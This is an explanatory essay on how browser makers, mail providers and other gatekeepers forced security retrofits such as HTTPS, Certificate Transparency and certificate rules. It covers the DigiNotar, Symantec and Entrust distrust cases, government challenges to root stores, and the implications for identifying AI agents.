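# Dominant gatekeepers as enforcers of internet security, from web encryption to the identity of AI agents

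## Why security fixes to the internet stalled when adoption was voluntary, up to 2010

The designers of the internet's main protocols gave little thought to hostile users. Engineers later wrote security features for the web, email and the domain name system, and then had to persuade millions of independent operators to install them. A security feature added to a protocol already in wide use is a security retrofit. Many retrofits stalled for a decade or more. Several that did spread owed much to a gatekeeper, a company through which so much traffic passes that others must meet its technical conditions to reach the public. Browser makers played this role for web encryption, and large mail providers did so for sender authentication. Since about 2025, a few companies have begun to play it for AI agents, which are programs driven by an AI model that read or act on websites for a user. Website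 operators want to know which agent, or whose agent, is sending them requests. The internet's older protocols had the same problem, and their history shows what happens when the solution depends on voluntary adoption.

### What a browser checks

A website is a collection of pages on a server, a computer that waits for requests. A browser, such as Chrome or Firefox, sends those requests and displays the responses. When someone types example.com, the browser looks up its numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. It then contacts the server at that address over HTTP, the web's basic protocol, and the server returns the page.

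In the original design, the browser could not check that the machine answering for example.com belonged to the site's owner. Anyone on the path between them, such as the operator of a café's wireless network, could read the page, alter it or answer in the website's place. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) notes that HTTP at first had no protection even for credit card numbers, and that its early login method sent passwords in plain text. Receiving mail servers likewise could not verify the sender's address on a message, so a swindler anywhere on the network could write in a bank's name. Engineers describe this flaw in the web and email by saying that the protocols did not authenticate the parties.

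HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, uses certificates to deal with the problem on the web. A site's operator generates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Anyone with the public key can check that the server holds the secret one, and the browser and server can then agree on encryption that outsiders cannot read. But an impostor can publish a key too, so a third organisation, a certificate authority (CA), signs a certificate stating that a particular key belongs to a particular website. The browser accepts the certificate only if the signature leads back to a CA in the root store, a list that came with the browser or the operating system. Root programs, at Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla for example, decide which CAs are on the list. In the Common CA Database's *The View from Here* (2025), the people who run these programs say they decide on behalf of their users,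 who can add exceptions but seldom have a reason to.

Later sections also discuss content delivery networks and user-agent strings. A content delivery network (CDN) is a company whose servers sit between many websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering visitors. Its scale lets it do this for a fraction of what a site would pay to do it alone. A user-agent string is a line of text that every browser includes in each request, giving the program's name and version. Nothing verifies this text, so a script can easily send Chrome's string.

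### Why nobody wanted to go first

Ozment and Schechter (2006) give the standard account of the adoption problem in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*. They treat the users of a secure protocol as a smaller network inside the existing one. Each user i has a fixed cost cᵢ of joining and gets a benefit bᵢ(A), which depends on the set A of users who have joined and never falls as that set grows. People join only once the benefit exceeds the cost. A voluntary rollout can therefore reach n users only if they can join in some order where each user's benefit exceeds their cost when their turn comes. If no one would gain by joining first, no such order exists and adoption stays at zero, even when everyone would be better off if everyone switched.

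Authentication is even harder to get adopted. Suppose Bob's mail program can verify signatures and he receives an unsigned message that seems to come from Alice. If Alice signs all her mail, the message is a forgery, but if she has never heard of signatures, it is probably genuine. Bob cannot tell which, so he has to treat all unsigned mail alike. If he accepts it, he loses the main benefit of checking signatures, and if he rejects it, he cuts himself off from everyone who has not adopted them, which early on is nearly everyone. The benefit therefore has to outweigh both the effort of installing the feature and the loss of the old network, so far more people must adopt it before it spreads on its own.

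In 2006, browsers had no secure way of knowing which sites should offer HTTPS, so they still tried plain HTTP first. Most secure sites used that insecure connection to redirect visitors to the encrypted version, and an attacker could interfere with the redirect. Users were supposed to notice whether encryption was on, a job that Ozment and Schechter said had "proven intractable for most."

Thaler and Aboba, writing for the internet's main standards community, found in a series of case studies that a protocol's early success depended mainly on whether it met a real need and whether early adopters benefited even if the rest of the internet did nothing. Protocols succeeded most easily when the people who had to do the work also benefited from it. Security made little difference at this stage, because attackers mostly ignore a protocol until it has enough users to be worth attacking. If so, this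 explains why security has to be retrofitted. The protocols that succeed are often those built without it, and by the time attackers take an interest, a huge number of users would have to change.

In 2006, an HTTPS certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and encryption took a lot of computing power. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, and it became common among merchants and financial institutions, but few other sites chose to adopt it. Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 certificates on the whole web, when .com alone had 40 million registered names.

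They listed several ways to get security fixes adopted: a mandate for everyone, a mandate for some, bundling the fix with something people already want, helping individual organisations adopt it internally, coordinating a group of early adopters, and subsidies. They dismissed a mandate for everyone as unworkable because no government's authority covers the whole internet. A browser maker, however, can apply one rule to users in nearly every country with its next update.

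### A small model with a gatekeeper in it

A stripped-down version of the problem makes the gatekeeper's contribution visible. Suppose a site adopts a retrofit when

b·f + s·q·V > c

Here b is the benefit to the site if all clients check for the feature, and f is the share of clients that check. The gatekeeper's share of the site's visitors is s, and q is the share of those visitors who leave when they see a warning. V is the value to the site of all its visits, and c is the cost of adopting. The term b·f is the ordinary benefit of security, and s·q·V is the loss the site avoids by complying.

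In this illustrative example, b = 150, c = 100, V = 1,000, and one client in ten checks, so f = 0.1. Without a gatekeeper, adopting would bring the site a benefit of 15 at a cost of 100, so it does not adopt. It would adopt only once two thirds of all clients checked. If a browser used by 65% of visitors shows a warning that drives away a fifth of those visitors, the site would lose 0.65 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 130 by not adopting. Avoiding that loss raises the total benefit of adopting to 145, which exceeds the cost, so the site adopts.

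| Situation | b·f | s·q·V | Total | Adopts at a cost of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gatekeeper | 15 | 0 | 15 | No |
| Browser with 65% of visitors starts checking by default | 102.75 | 0 | 102.75 | Barely |
| Same browser warns, and a fifth of its users leave | 15 | 130 | 145 | Yes |
| Browser with 10% of visitors refuses to connect | 15 | 100 | 115 | Yes |
| Warning as above, but the feature is worth only 50 to the site | 5 | 130 | 135 | Yes |

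The middle rows correspond to the three things a gatekeeper can do. It can change a default so that its software checks automatically, which raises f in the model, here from 0.1 to 0.685 if a tenth of the remaining clients already check. A default can also lower the cost. For example, a CDN that switches encryption on for all its customers brings c close to zero for each of them. The gatekeeper can also warn users, which makes q larger than zero, or refuse service, which pushes q towards one. The warning and refusal rows leave f unchanged to keep the effects separate, although in practice a browser that warns also checks.

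The refusal row assumes that visitors who hit a blocked page give up on the site. If they open another browser instead, the site loses little and the gatekeeper loses a user. This largely explains why browser makers did not force HTTPS on everyone in 2006. So few certificates existed that a browser that warned about every unencrypted page would have warned almost constantly, and people would have learned to ignore the warnings or switched to a competitor. Browser makers started marking unencrypted pages as insecure only in the later 2010s, when much more of the web supported encryption.

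In the last row, the site installs the feature even though it is worth at most 50 to the site, half of what it costs. Ozment and Schechter call an adopter whose costs exceed its benefits a "loser". The adoption may still be good overall, since other people can gain from the site's security, or it may be pure waste. The inequality can't be used to tell which, because a gatekeeper's penalty works equally well for a valuable rule and a useless one. The gatekeeper is choosing which costs other people must bear, and somebody has to check that the choice is a good one.

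How hard that checking is depends on whether the gatekeeper is setting a rule, such as a technical standard that every certificate must meet, or deciding an individual case, such as whether a particular CA still deserves trust. The gatekeeper can publish a rule that applies to everyone, and others can dispute it before it takes effect, but a party subject to an individual decision may have nobody to appeal to.

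Root programs have both powers. They agree on minimum requirements for all CAs through the CA/Browser Forum, whose members include browser makers and CAs. Each program then writes its own policy, which is often stricter, and decides on individual CAs on its own timetable. According to the Common CA Database, applicants go through six weeks of public discussion, and CAs must pass an outside audit every year and report incidents publicly, so case-by-case decisions at least leave a public record.

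Nottingham notes in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* that each large mail provider has its own methods for spotting junk mail, and that a small mail server has "little recourse" if a large provider judges it unwanted.

### Do retrofits really need a gatekeeper?

An obvious objection is that a collection of successful retrofits, each with a dominant company behind it, includes only the cases that fit. The claim needs testing against retrofits that spread without such a company and ones that did not spread at all.

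SSH is the best counterexample. It lets a person log in to a distant computer and type commands, and it took over from telnet, which did the same job but sent passwords unencrypted. SSH replaced telnet instead of adding a feature to it, but its users faced the same decision. Tatu Ylönen wrote it after someone stole passwords from his university's network, and released it in July 1995. *How and Why More Secure Technologies Succeed in Legacy Markets* (Rosasco and Larochelle, 2003) reports about 20,000 users by the end of that year and an estimated two million by the end of 2000. SSH spread even though Microsoft, the dominant software company of the period, did not include an SSH client in Windows.

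SSH did not need the rest of the internet to adopt it. Most people log in to only a few machines, often run by their own employer or university, and the administrator of those machines can install the server, tell everyone to switch and turn telnet off. In the model, f covers only the clients of one organisation, and one person can raise it to nearly 1 in an afternoon. A contributor to the Cryptography mailing list made the same point in *Why are some protocols hard to deploy?*, writing that an administrator who wanted secure access to a server could set it up in minutes without anyone else's cooperation. SSH also did not need CAs. The client accepts a server's key the first time it connects and warns the user if the key later changes. Thaler and Aboba write that users loved this leap of faith, although experts disliked it.

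WEP, the first encryption scheme for wireless networks, was badly designed, but each network's owner could switch it on without waiting for others, and it spread widely.

Even so, a security tool did not always spread just because people could adopt it without waiting for others. Secure replacements for FTP, the old file-transfer protocol, came from the same community in the same years as SSH, but their adoption lagged well behind. Rosasco and Larochelle attribute this to competing standards that did not work together, too few easy graphical programs, and the lack of an added convenience comparable to SSH's handling of remote windows. The perceived danger was also smaller, because a stolen FTP password often hurt only its owner, while a stolen login could open up the whole system.

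DNSSEC adds signatures to the DNS so that whoever looks up example.com can check that the answer comes from the domain's owner. The DNS root signs the key of .com, .com signs the key of example.com, and example.com signs its own records. This protects users only if the domain's owner signs, the bodies above it vouch for its key, and somebody on the user's side checks the signatures. The US government was preparing to require DNSSEC in some of its own agencies and was paying for free software. Ozment and Schechter expected a combination of such measures to bring widespread adoption among those who would benefit, though they would not say how fast.

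APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts validation at 36% and secure delegation at 7% in 2025, some twenty years after the standard. The validation figure is the share of users whose DNS service checks signatures. APNIC's *How we measure* (2023) describes the test, which counts how many users fail to reach a name with a deliberately invalid signature. Whether signatures are checked depends mostly on what the user's internet provider chooses. CircleID points out that the delegation figure is the one that shows what domain owners chose. Traffic data show even weaker adoption. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public DNS service, puts the share of queries for signed domains at 9.90% in the third quarter of 2026, and the share validated end to end at 0.57%.

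DNSSEC creates almost the opposite incentive to a browser warning. A DNS service that checks signatures rejects a name with a broken signature but still answers for a name with none. An owner who ignores DNSSEC therefore loses no visitors, while one who adopts it and makes a mistake can become unreachable for a large part of the public. So s·q·V is zero for owners who stay out, and those who join must add the risk of a mistake to c. According to APNIC, that risk has kept cautious operators away.

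The alternative to punishing refusal is to make adoption easier, and DNSSEC offers some hope of this. Several national registries, including those of Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic, can now update the necessary records automatically. Most of the registries that do this are in European countries with high DNSSEC rates, but it is hard to say whether automation raised the rates or countries already keen on DNSSEC automated first. Gatekeepers can also delay security fixes as well as impose them. Automation for .com and the other generic domains needs approval from ICANN, the organisation that oversees domain names, and ICANN had not given it as of February 2026. The .com domain has 159.4 million names, which is 42% of all domains.

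Encrypted email is the hardest case for any simple theory of why security fixes stalled. PGP, which dates from 1991, leaves people to exchange keys among themselves. S/MIME relies on certificates and has long been built into ordinary mail programs. Neither caught on with the general public. Stransky, Wiese and colleagues studied the use of both at one university in *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2023). They note that email still travels in plain text by default and that earlier research had found many problems with managing keys and with the programs themselves. For *S/MINE* (2025), Öndarö, Kaspereit and colleagues collected more than 41 million S/MIME certificates from public address books and found 38 million suitable for use in mail programs, though a certificate in an address book does not show that its owner signs or encrypts anything.

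Microsoft was a potential gatekeeper for S/MIME because its mail programs were the most widely used. The blog post *Understand the importance of a key in crypto design* recalls that these programs could sign and encrypt messages after the user ticked two boxes. The user also had to obtain a certificate, which was free but a nuisance. Microsoft left the boxes unticked by default. A 2007 essay, *H3*, blamed S/MIME's tiny take-up on this habit of making security optional. That may be right, but automatic signing would have been of little use to people without certificates, so Microsoft would have had to solve that problem too. The case does show that a company's dominance does not increase adoption unless the company uses it.

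Security retrofits do not always need gatekeepers, as SSH and WEP show. But a retrofit rarely spreads by itself when its value depends on strangers also adopting it, and a gatekeeper is one way to start adoption. Comparing technologies gives only weak evidence for this, because DNSSEC, PGP and S/MIME were also hard to use, and no one can say how they would have done had they been easy. HTTPS offers a better comparison, because the technology was the same for everybody in 2006, yet it became common among merchants, where the card companies could insist on it, and stayed rare elsewhere. Merchants also had more to protect than the average site, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it is about as close to a controlled test as the period before 2010 offers.

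### Theories of the gatekeeper's power

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines the power that such a position gives states, using financial messaging and internet communications as cases. Large networks tend to grow hubs, a few points with far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut an adversary off, which they call the chokepoint effect. In finance, the United States and its allies could do both. On the internet, they argued, the United States could oblige the companies at the hubs to hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other countries be cut out of the network.

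Farrell and Newman's theory is about states, but the definition Drezner (2020) gives in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* covers any "actor" that exploits its place in a network to gain bargaining power, which includes companies such as browser makers. A root program can make a foreign CA's certificates useless to most of the public without approval from a court or legislature. This is a chokepoint in Farrell and Newman's sense, though on their account the American state could not order its use against another country. For security retrofits, the company may therefore matter more than the government that has jurisdiction over it.

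Nottingham applies the same two effects to internet standards. He calls a function centralised when a single entity, or a small group, can exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from it. He accepts that some centralisation is necessary, since the DNS needs one agreed root and the web's trust model needs CAs, and that concentration can make beneficial controls possible. He worries most where centralisation is not widely thought necessary, where nobody can hold the powerful party to account, and where that party's favourites become impossible to displace. He thinks standards bodies can do little about it, because adoption of their standards is voluntary and economic pressures can concentrate even a protocol that anyone may run. For example, anyone can operate a mail server, but measures against junk mail have made this so laborious that many people leave it to a large provider.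 He recommends keeping switching easy, and letting an intermediary into a connection only when one of the parties has asked for it, with no more access than its task requires.

Schneier (2012), in *When It Comes to Security, We're Back to Feudalism*, argues that users give up control to Apple, Google or Microsoft in return for protection, much as vassals did with their lords. He concedes that this is a good deal for most people, because the companies handle security better than their customers would. But he objects that the bargain binds only the users. The companies do not let even large customers audit them, can act on a whim, and will put their own interests first when it matters. Medieval lords often broke their word too, until law and the centralised state gave both sides enforceable rights, and he wants governments to do the same for the internet.

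Web certificates only partly fit this picture, because the CAs, at least, are subject to written rules and public audits. Nottingham counts the CA/Browser Forum as a real form of governance but warns that such bodies can be captured by the interests they are supposed to govern. The root programs are more confident. Through the Common CA Database, they credit their joint oversight with preventing both regulatory capture and anti-competitive behaviour, though this is their own account. Shortly before Schneier wrote, browser makers had shown how much their power to refuse a CA mattered by withdrawing trust from the Dutch CA DigiNotar after intruders broke into its systems in 2011.

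## Browser makers take control of certificate authorities, and governments object, 2011 to 2026

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries, and the Dutch government was among its customers. It had no legitimate reason to issue certificates for Google, but a browser in Tehran would accept a DigiNotar certificate for google.com because browsers let every certificate authority in their root stores issue certificates for any site.

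The worst-run CA therefore set the level of safety for everyone. If a browser trusts n CAs, and each independently has a chance p of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 CAs and a p of 1%, that is 63%. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a bank gained little by choosing a careful CA, because it was still exposed to the other 99. *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet*, by Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava, recounts how Arnbak, Asghari and colleagues identified a "weakest link" problem and a race to the bottom among CAs, since customers could not tell a secure CA from a sloppy one.

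Low prices don't explain DigiNotar's security failure, though. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla noted in the comments under its *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) that DigiNotar's certificates cost about a thousand euros.

### The breach and the response

The Dutch security firm Fox-IT reconstructed the break-in for the government in *Black Tulip* (2012). The firm found that the intruder entered DigiNotar's outer web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network segment that held the CA servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. It did not tell Mozilla, although some of the certificates were for Mozilla's add-ons site.

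One certificate that DigiNotar had missed covered every Google subdomain. Attackers used it for weeks to place themselves between Google and its users, most likely by feeding false addresses to DNS servers, until somebody posted the certificate publicly on 28 August. Fox-IT could estimate the number of victims because many browsers checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid. Those checks came from 298,140 IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The count is rough, since several people can share an address and some old browsers never ran the check.

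Fox-IT found 531 false certificates but could not rule out more, because the intruder had controlled all eight CA servers and someone had tampered with the logs stored on them. Browser makers could not block certificates they didn't know about, so the only safe course was to stop trusting the CA.

On 29 August 2011, Google announced that it would disable DigiNotar in Chrome, and on 3 September it extended this to every CA that DigiNotar operated (*An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks*, 2011). Mozilla removed DigiNotar permanently, citing DigiNotar's silence, the unknown scope of the breach and reports of real attacks. Mozilla at first exempted certificates that DigiNotar issued under the Dutch state's own root, because the government's computer emergency team had judged them safe. The government then audited DigiNotar and withdrew that judgement, and Mozilla dropped the exemption.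 Fox-IT later confirmed that the intruder had also compromised the server that issued government certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September.

Comodo, one of the three largest CAs, had also been attacked in March 2011, resulting in nine false certificates, but it stayed in the root stores. Mozilla said this was because Comodo had reported the incident immediately and helped to contain it. One commenter under Mozilla's post said Comodo was among the CAs that were too big to fail. Both explanations fit the facts, and the question of whether size protected a CA from removal came up again in the browser makers' dispute with Symantec.

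### Rules by vote, and what happened when a vote failed

The CA/Browser Forum dates from 2005, when Comodo called a meeting in New York. One participant told Grindal and colleagues that the purpose was to "come up with a plan to kill DV Certs". Domain-validated (DV) certificates confirm only that the applicant controls a domain name, and cheap ones were undercutting the established CAs. The forum, which now polices certificates, therefore began partly as an attempt by incumbents to get browser makers to shut out cheaper rivals.

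The DigiNotar breach turned the CA/Browser Forum into something closer to a regulator. In November 2011 the Forum finalised its Baseline Requirements, which took effect in July 2012 and cover matters such as how CAs check applicants, how long keys must be, when CAs must revoke a certificate and what auditors must examine. A change to the rules needs two thirds of the votes cast by CAs and more than half of those cast by browser makers. In 2023 the Forum had 55 voting CAs and 11 voting browser makers. Website owners and the public have no votes, but Grindal and colleagues treat CAs as stand-ins for website owners and browser makers as stand-ins for the public.

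They counted 192 ballots since 2013, of which 156 passed, mostly with near-unanimous support. CAs backed 11 proposals that browser makers opposed, and browser makers backed four that CAs opposed. Either side could block a ballot, but only browser makers could impose a rejected rule anyway, as they did after a vote in September 2019. Google had proposed cutting the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 825 days to about 13 months. All seven participating browser makers voted in favour, but only 35% of the CAs did, so the ballot failed. Apple then announced that it would impose the limit through its own root program, and Mozilla and Google followed.

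In April 2025 the Forum voted on a much deeper cut, proposed by Apple and endorsed by Google, Mozilla and the CA Sectigo. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 CAs in favour, none against and five abstaining, with all four participating browser makers voting yes. Some CAs may have been persuaded by the argument, and several sell tools that automate renewal. But CAs also remembered 2019, and a no vote would probably have achieved little.

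The argument for short lifetimes is that a certificate records what was true on the day the CA issued it, but domains change owners and keys leak. A CA can revoke a certificate early, but browsers then have to check for the revocation, and those checks are slow, often fail and raise privacy problems. A browser can enforce an expiry date without contacting anyone. The ballot also limits how long a CA may reuse a check that the applicant controls the domain, which matters just as much. If a CA could use a 398-day-old check to issue a 398-day certificate, the check would be 796 days old when the certificate expired.

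| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Certificates a site needs per year | Greatest age of the domain check at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 0.9 | 796 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 1.8 | 400 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3.7 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 | 57 days |

Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* lists the same dates for the lifetimes. The 200-day step is now in force, as CA/Browser Forum (2026) confirmed in July in a proposal to delete outdated 398-day limits from another of its documents. The later steps will hardly affect sites that renew automatically, but sites that still install certificates by hand, which had no vote on the rule, will have to do it about eight times a year.

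### Certificate Transparency

The Baseline Requirements told CAs how to behave, but DigiNotar had shown that a CA might not know, or might not admit, what it had issued. Several Google employees published a remedy in June 2013. Under Certificate Transparency, a certificate has to appear in a public log before browsers will accept it:

1. The CA prepares a draft of the certificate and sends it to one or more logs, which various companies run.
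2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate to its public record within a fixed time, usually a day.
3. The CA puts the timestamps into the finished certificate, and the site's operator installs it.
4. When a visitor connects, the browser looks for timestamps from logs that its maker recognises, and refuses the connection if there are too few.
5. Anyone can read the logs. Site owners, or services that they hire, search them for certificates that nobody at the site requested.

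The logs would be of little use if their operators could delete entries unnoticed. To prevent this, the software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each certificate, hashes these together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. The log's operator signs this final hash. Changing any old entry would change the final hash, and anyone who had kept an earlier one could prove it. Proving that a given certificate is in a log of a billion takes only about 30 hashes, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

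Public logging does not stop a certificate authority from issuing a false certificate. But an attacker who wants browsers to accept the certificate must publish it in a log, where the site's real owner may see it. Iranian users would have been much safer in 2011 if the attackers had needed to post their false Google certificate in a log that Google was watching. Logging helps a small site less if its owner never checks the logs.

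Many CAs disliked the extra work. At a Forum meeting in 2014, Google's Ryan Sleevi said that transparency was "certainly not in the interests of some CAs", because their business interests did not match Google's security goals. Google did not need their votes. Grindal and colleagues note that root programs enforce transparency through their own policies, outside the Baseline Requirements. Chrome required logging for extended-validation certificates, the most thoroughly checked type, from the beginning of 2015, and for all new certificates from the end of April 2018. Apple imposed a similar rule later that year. Since 15 June 2026, the policy that the Chrome Root Program (2026) published in February has also required CAs to log the draft of a certificate before issuing it.

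CAs' compliance improved over these years. Grindal and colleagues cite a study that found errors in more than 12% of certificates issued in 2012 but only 0.02% of those issued in 2017. Transparency can't explain all of the improvement, because Chrome did not yet require every certificate to be logged. The low rate is also due in large part to a few very large CAs, including Let's Encrypt, the free and automated CA that opened in 2015.

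### Symantec and Entrust lose their place

In September 2015 Google found through the logs that Thawte, a CA belonging to Symantec, had issued an extended-validation certificate for google.com during a test. Symantec was much larger than DigiNotar and was then the biggest CA in the market, with over 30% of the web's valid certificates. Google later alleged that Symantec's CAs had improperly issued more than 30,000 certificates over the years, but Symantec admitted to 127. Google also complained that Symantec had let at least four outside organisations cause certificates to be issued without proper supervision.

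Google published its final plan in July 2017. In April 2018, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 it stopped accepting the rest of those issued from Symantec's old systems. Site operators had to replace their certificates in time or lose their Chrome visitors to an error page. DigiCert, which had bought Symantec's certificate business in the meantime, supplied replacements. Mozilla postponed the last step of its own phase-out by about two months because more than 1% of the top million sites had not yet switched.

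Browser makers removed Symantec even though it was the market leader, which counts against the idea that Comodo survived because of its size. Symantec's market position did delay its removal, which took three years from the first finding, while DigiNotar was removed within a week of the Google certificate's appearance. Symantec's case was also less urgent, since nobody was known to be attacking users with its certificates.

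Entrust had a small share of the web, but its customers included large banks and government bodies. In spring 2024 it disclosed in public incident reports that it had issued thousands of extended-validation certificates that broke formatting rules and had failed to revoke them on time, partly because customers found replacing them disruptive. In June Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing several years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Chrome's cut-off came on 11 November, and Apple and Mozilla set theirs for later that month. Entrust began reselling another CA's certificates and in January 2025 sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

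The root programs removed Entrust for breaking rules and failing to fix the causes. Nobody had shown that a user was harmed. An intruder had stolen files from Entrust's internal corporate systems in 2022, but the theft was not known to have affected its certificates. Browser makers had used their power against DigiNotar in an emergency, and by 2024 they were using it for routine discipline.

Distrusting a CA had also become less destructive. In what Google calls a phase-out, Chrome still accepts certificates whose log timestamps predate the cut-off, and rejects later ones. A CA can't evade the cut-off by backdating certificates, because the timestamps come from the logs. Entrust's customers could keep their certificates until they expired and then buy new ones elsewhere, whereas many of Symantec's customers had to replace certificates months before they expired.

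Neither company could appeal to an independent body, and the organisation that brought the complaint also heard the arguments. But both companies could argue their case in public forums, and Symantec won some changes to an earlier, harsher version of Google's plan.

### Certificates that identify the visitor

A certificate lists the uses its issuer permits. Website certificates from public CAs often allowed a server to identify itself to visitors and a program to identify itself to a server it was contacting. In mutual TLS, both sides of a connection present certificates. Mail and chat servers sometimes use mutual TLS with each other, and so do businesses whose computers exchange data.

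Google wants the root certificates in Chrome's store to serve websites only. Mixing uses has caused problems before, when payment terminals that relied on the same CAs as the web could not be updated easily and slowed the retirement of an insecure hashing method. Google's rule applies only to roots in Chrome's store, but a CA that wants to sell website certificates can hardly leave the store.

Let's Encrypt's *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025) gave June 2026 as Google's deadline for separating the two uses, but the February 2026 version of the policy made the change more gradual. Since 15 June 2026, any newly disclosed intermediate CA, which signs site certificates on a root's behalf, has had to be for servers only. Site certificates must also be for servers only from 15 March 2027. If a CA breaks either rule, the Chrome Root Program sets a cut-off 90 days after detecting the violation.

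Let's Encrypt used only a few weeks of the extra time. It limited its remaining option for client authentication to accounts that had used it before and scheduled the option to end on 8 July 2026 (Let's Encrypt, 2026). According to DigiCert's *Removing the client authentication EKU from public TLS certificates*, that company can keep including the client use until 1 March 2027, which leaves buyers about three months as of December 2026.

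This matters for AI agents because mutual TLS is one proposed way for bots to identify themselves. Suppose a travel company's agent contacts an airline's website. With a public certificate that permits client use, the agent could prove that it came from the travel company's domain, and the airline could check the certificate against a root store it already had. Once public CAs stop issuing such certificates, the travel company will need one from a private CA or a separate public hierarchy, and the airline will have to decide whether to trust that issuer. Browser makers have spent years deciding which CAs may vouch for websites. Unless somebody did the same work for agents, each website would have to do it alone.

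DigiCert (2025) reports that Chrome's team recognised the problem and named X9, a separate certificate system, as a good alternative for mutual TLS. DigiCert sells X9 certificates, so it has an interest in saying so. Google's rule removes the cheapest ready-made form of agent identity, although Google wrote the policy for website security and it does not mention agents. The rule does not ban client certificates or apply to companies' private CAs, and an agent's operator can still publish a signing key on its own HTTPS site.

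### A few lists behind most software

Google's decisions have such wide effect because few organisations maintain independent root stores. For *Tracing Your Roots*, Ma, Austgen and colleagues (2021) collected the 200 most common user-agent strings from ten minutes of traffic at a large CDN in April 2021. They identified the root stores behind 77% of them, added stores from other popular software and compared 619 historical snapshots from ten providers. Nearly all of this software got its list of trusted authorities, directly or by copying, from Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla. The copying is visible in the snapshots, though a ten-minute sample might miss some software.

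Google launched its own root program, the fourth, in September 2022. Copying root lists also creates a technical problem. Mozilla can distrust a CA partially, for instance by rejecting only its newer certificates, but many of the copied lists can only include or omit a root. Ma and colleagues found that some copies were almost two years out of date, and that the Linux distributions Debian and Ubuntu had restored Symantec roots that Mozilla only partly trusted.

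The market for certificates is also concentrated. Grindal and colleagues drew a random sample of one million web addresses from the Common Crawl archive in January 2023 and requested each site's certificate. About 487,000 sites responded within ten seconds, and 61% of the certificates came from Let's Encrypt. The sample gives every address equal weight, regardless of visitors, and leaves out slow or unencrypted sites, so it is weak evidence of which CAs protect the most traffic. On average, about 60% of the organisations that took part in Forum meetings had their headquarters in the United States.

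### What governments wanted

In the early 1990s many experts expected states to run this system. Mueller traces the plans in *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures*. In 1994 the American security expert Santosh Chokhani proposed a national hierarchy with a government-level authority at the top, and in 1995 Utah passed a law that made a state agency the root CA. Several governments also hoped that licensed CAs would help them get users' secret keys. Then Netscape shipped a browser with a built-in list of CAs in September 1995, and commercial CAs found they could do business without special laws. Mueller writes that "the true root authorities are the browser vendors".

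Mueller tested how far this holds in China, a country that cares a great deal about digital sovereignty. In late 2025 his team connected to a sample of sites under China's .cn domain through a server in Beijing and recorded who had issued each certificate. Foreign CAs, especially American ones, had issued a dominant share. He concludes that states take part in a largely denationalised system but do not rule it.

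In 2019 Kazakhstan tried to get round the browser makers' control of certificate authorities. Its internet providers told customers to install a government root certificate, which would let the state impersonate any website to them and read their traffic. Browsers normally accept roots that users add, because companies rely on this for their internal networks. In August 2019 Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the Kazakh root even on machines where the owner had installed it. The government had already suspended the scheme, but it tried again in December 2020, and the browser makers blocked the new certificate too. They overrode users' settings on the ground that the users had not really had a choice, which seems right in this case. It also means that a root added by a user works only as long as the browser maker allows it.

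Sanctions imposed after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine left some Russian banks and other organisations unable to renew certificates from foreign CAs. In March 2022, Russia's digital ministry began issuing free certificates from a national CA. Yandex's browser accepted them, but Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge did not, so people using those browsers had to install the state's root by hand or see warnings. The national CA gave sanctioned banks a way to keep their websites working, but it carried the same risk for their customers as the Kazakh scheme, since a state that holds a root key can impersonate any site to anyone who trusts that root.

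The Russian case counts against part of Mueller's argument. CAs are companies based in particular countries, and they comply when their governments impose sanctions. In 2019, Farrell and Newman doubted that the United States could demand that other countries be cut off from the internet's networks. Sanctions did not cut off Russia as a whole, but they showed that Western governments could shut particular organisations out of web security without changing a root store.

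The European Union had a more moderate aim. Article 45 of its eIDAS regulation on electronic identity, as revised in 2024, requires browser makers to recognise qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs) and to show users the identity information in them. QWACs state which person or company legally stands behind a website, and EU member states supervise their issuers. The EU argued that people should be able to see whom they are dealing with online. Browser makers had largely stopped displaying this information, and supporters of the law did not think a few mostly American companies should decide the matter for Europe.

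Browser makers and security researchers objected to a nearly final draft of the law in late 2023 that seemed to bar browsers from setting security requirements beyond the EU's own and from removing a bad issuer without official consent. They had little objection to identity labels themselves. In an open letter that November, hundreds of researchers warned that any member state could use an issuer it supervised to intercept the traffic of people across the EU. EU officials replied that QWACs were about identity and left encryption to the browsers. Lawmakers included a statement saying so in the final law's preamble. A separate article lets browser makers take precautions against a certificate if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity and notify the authorities.

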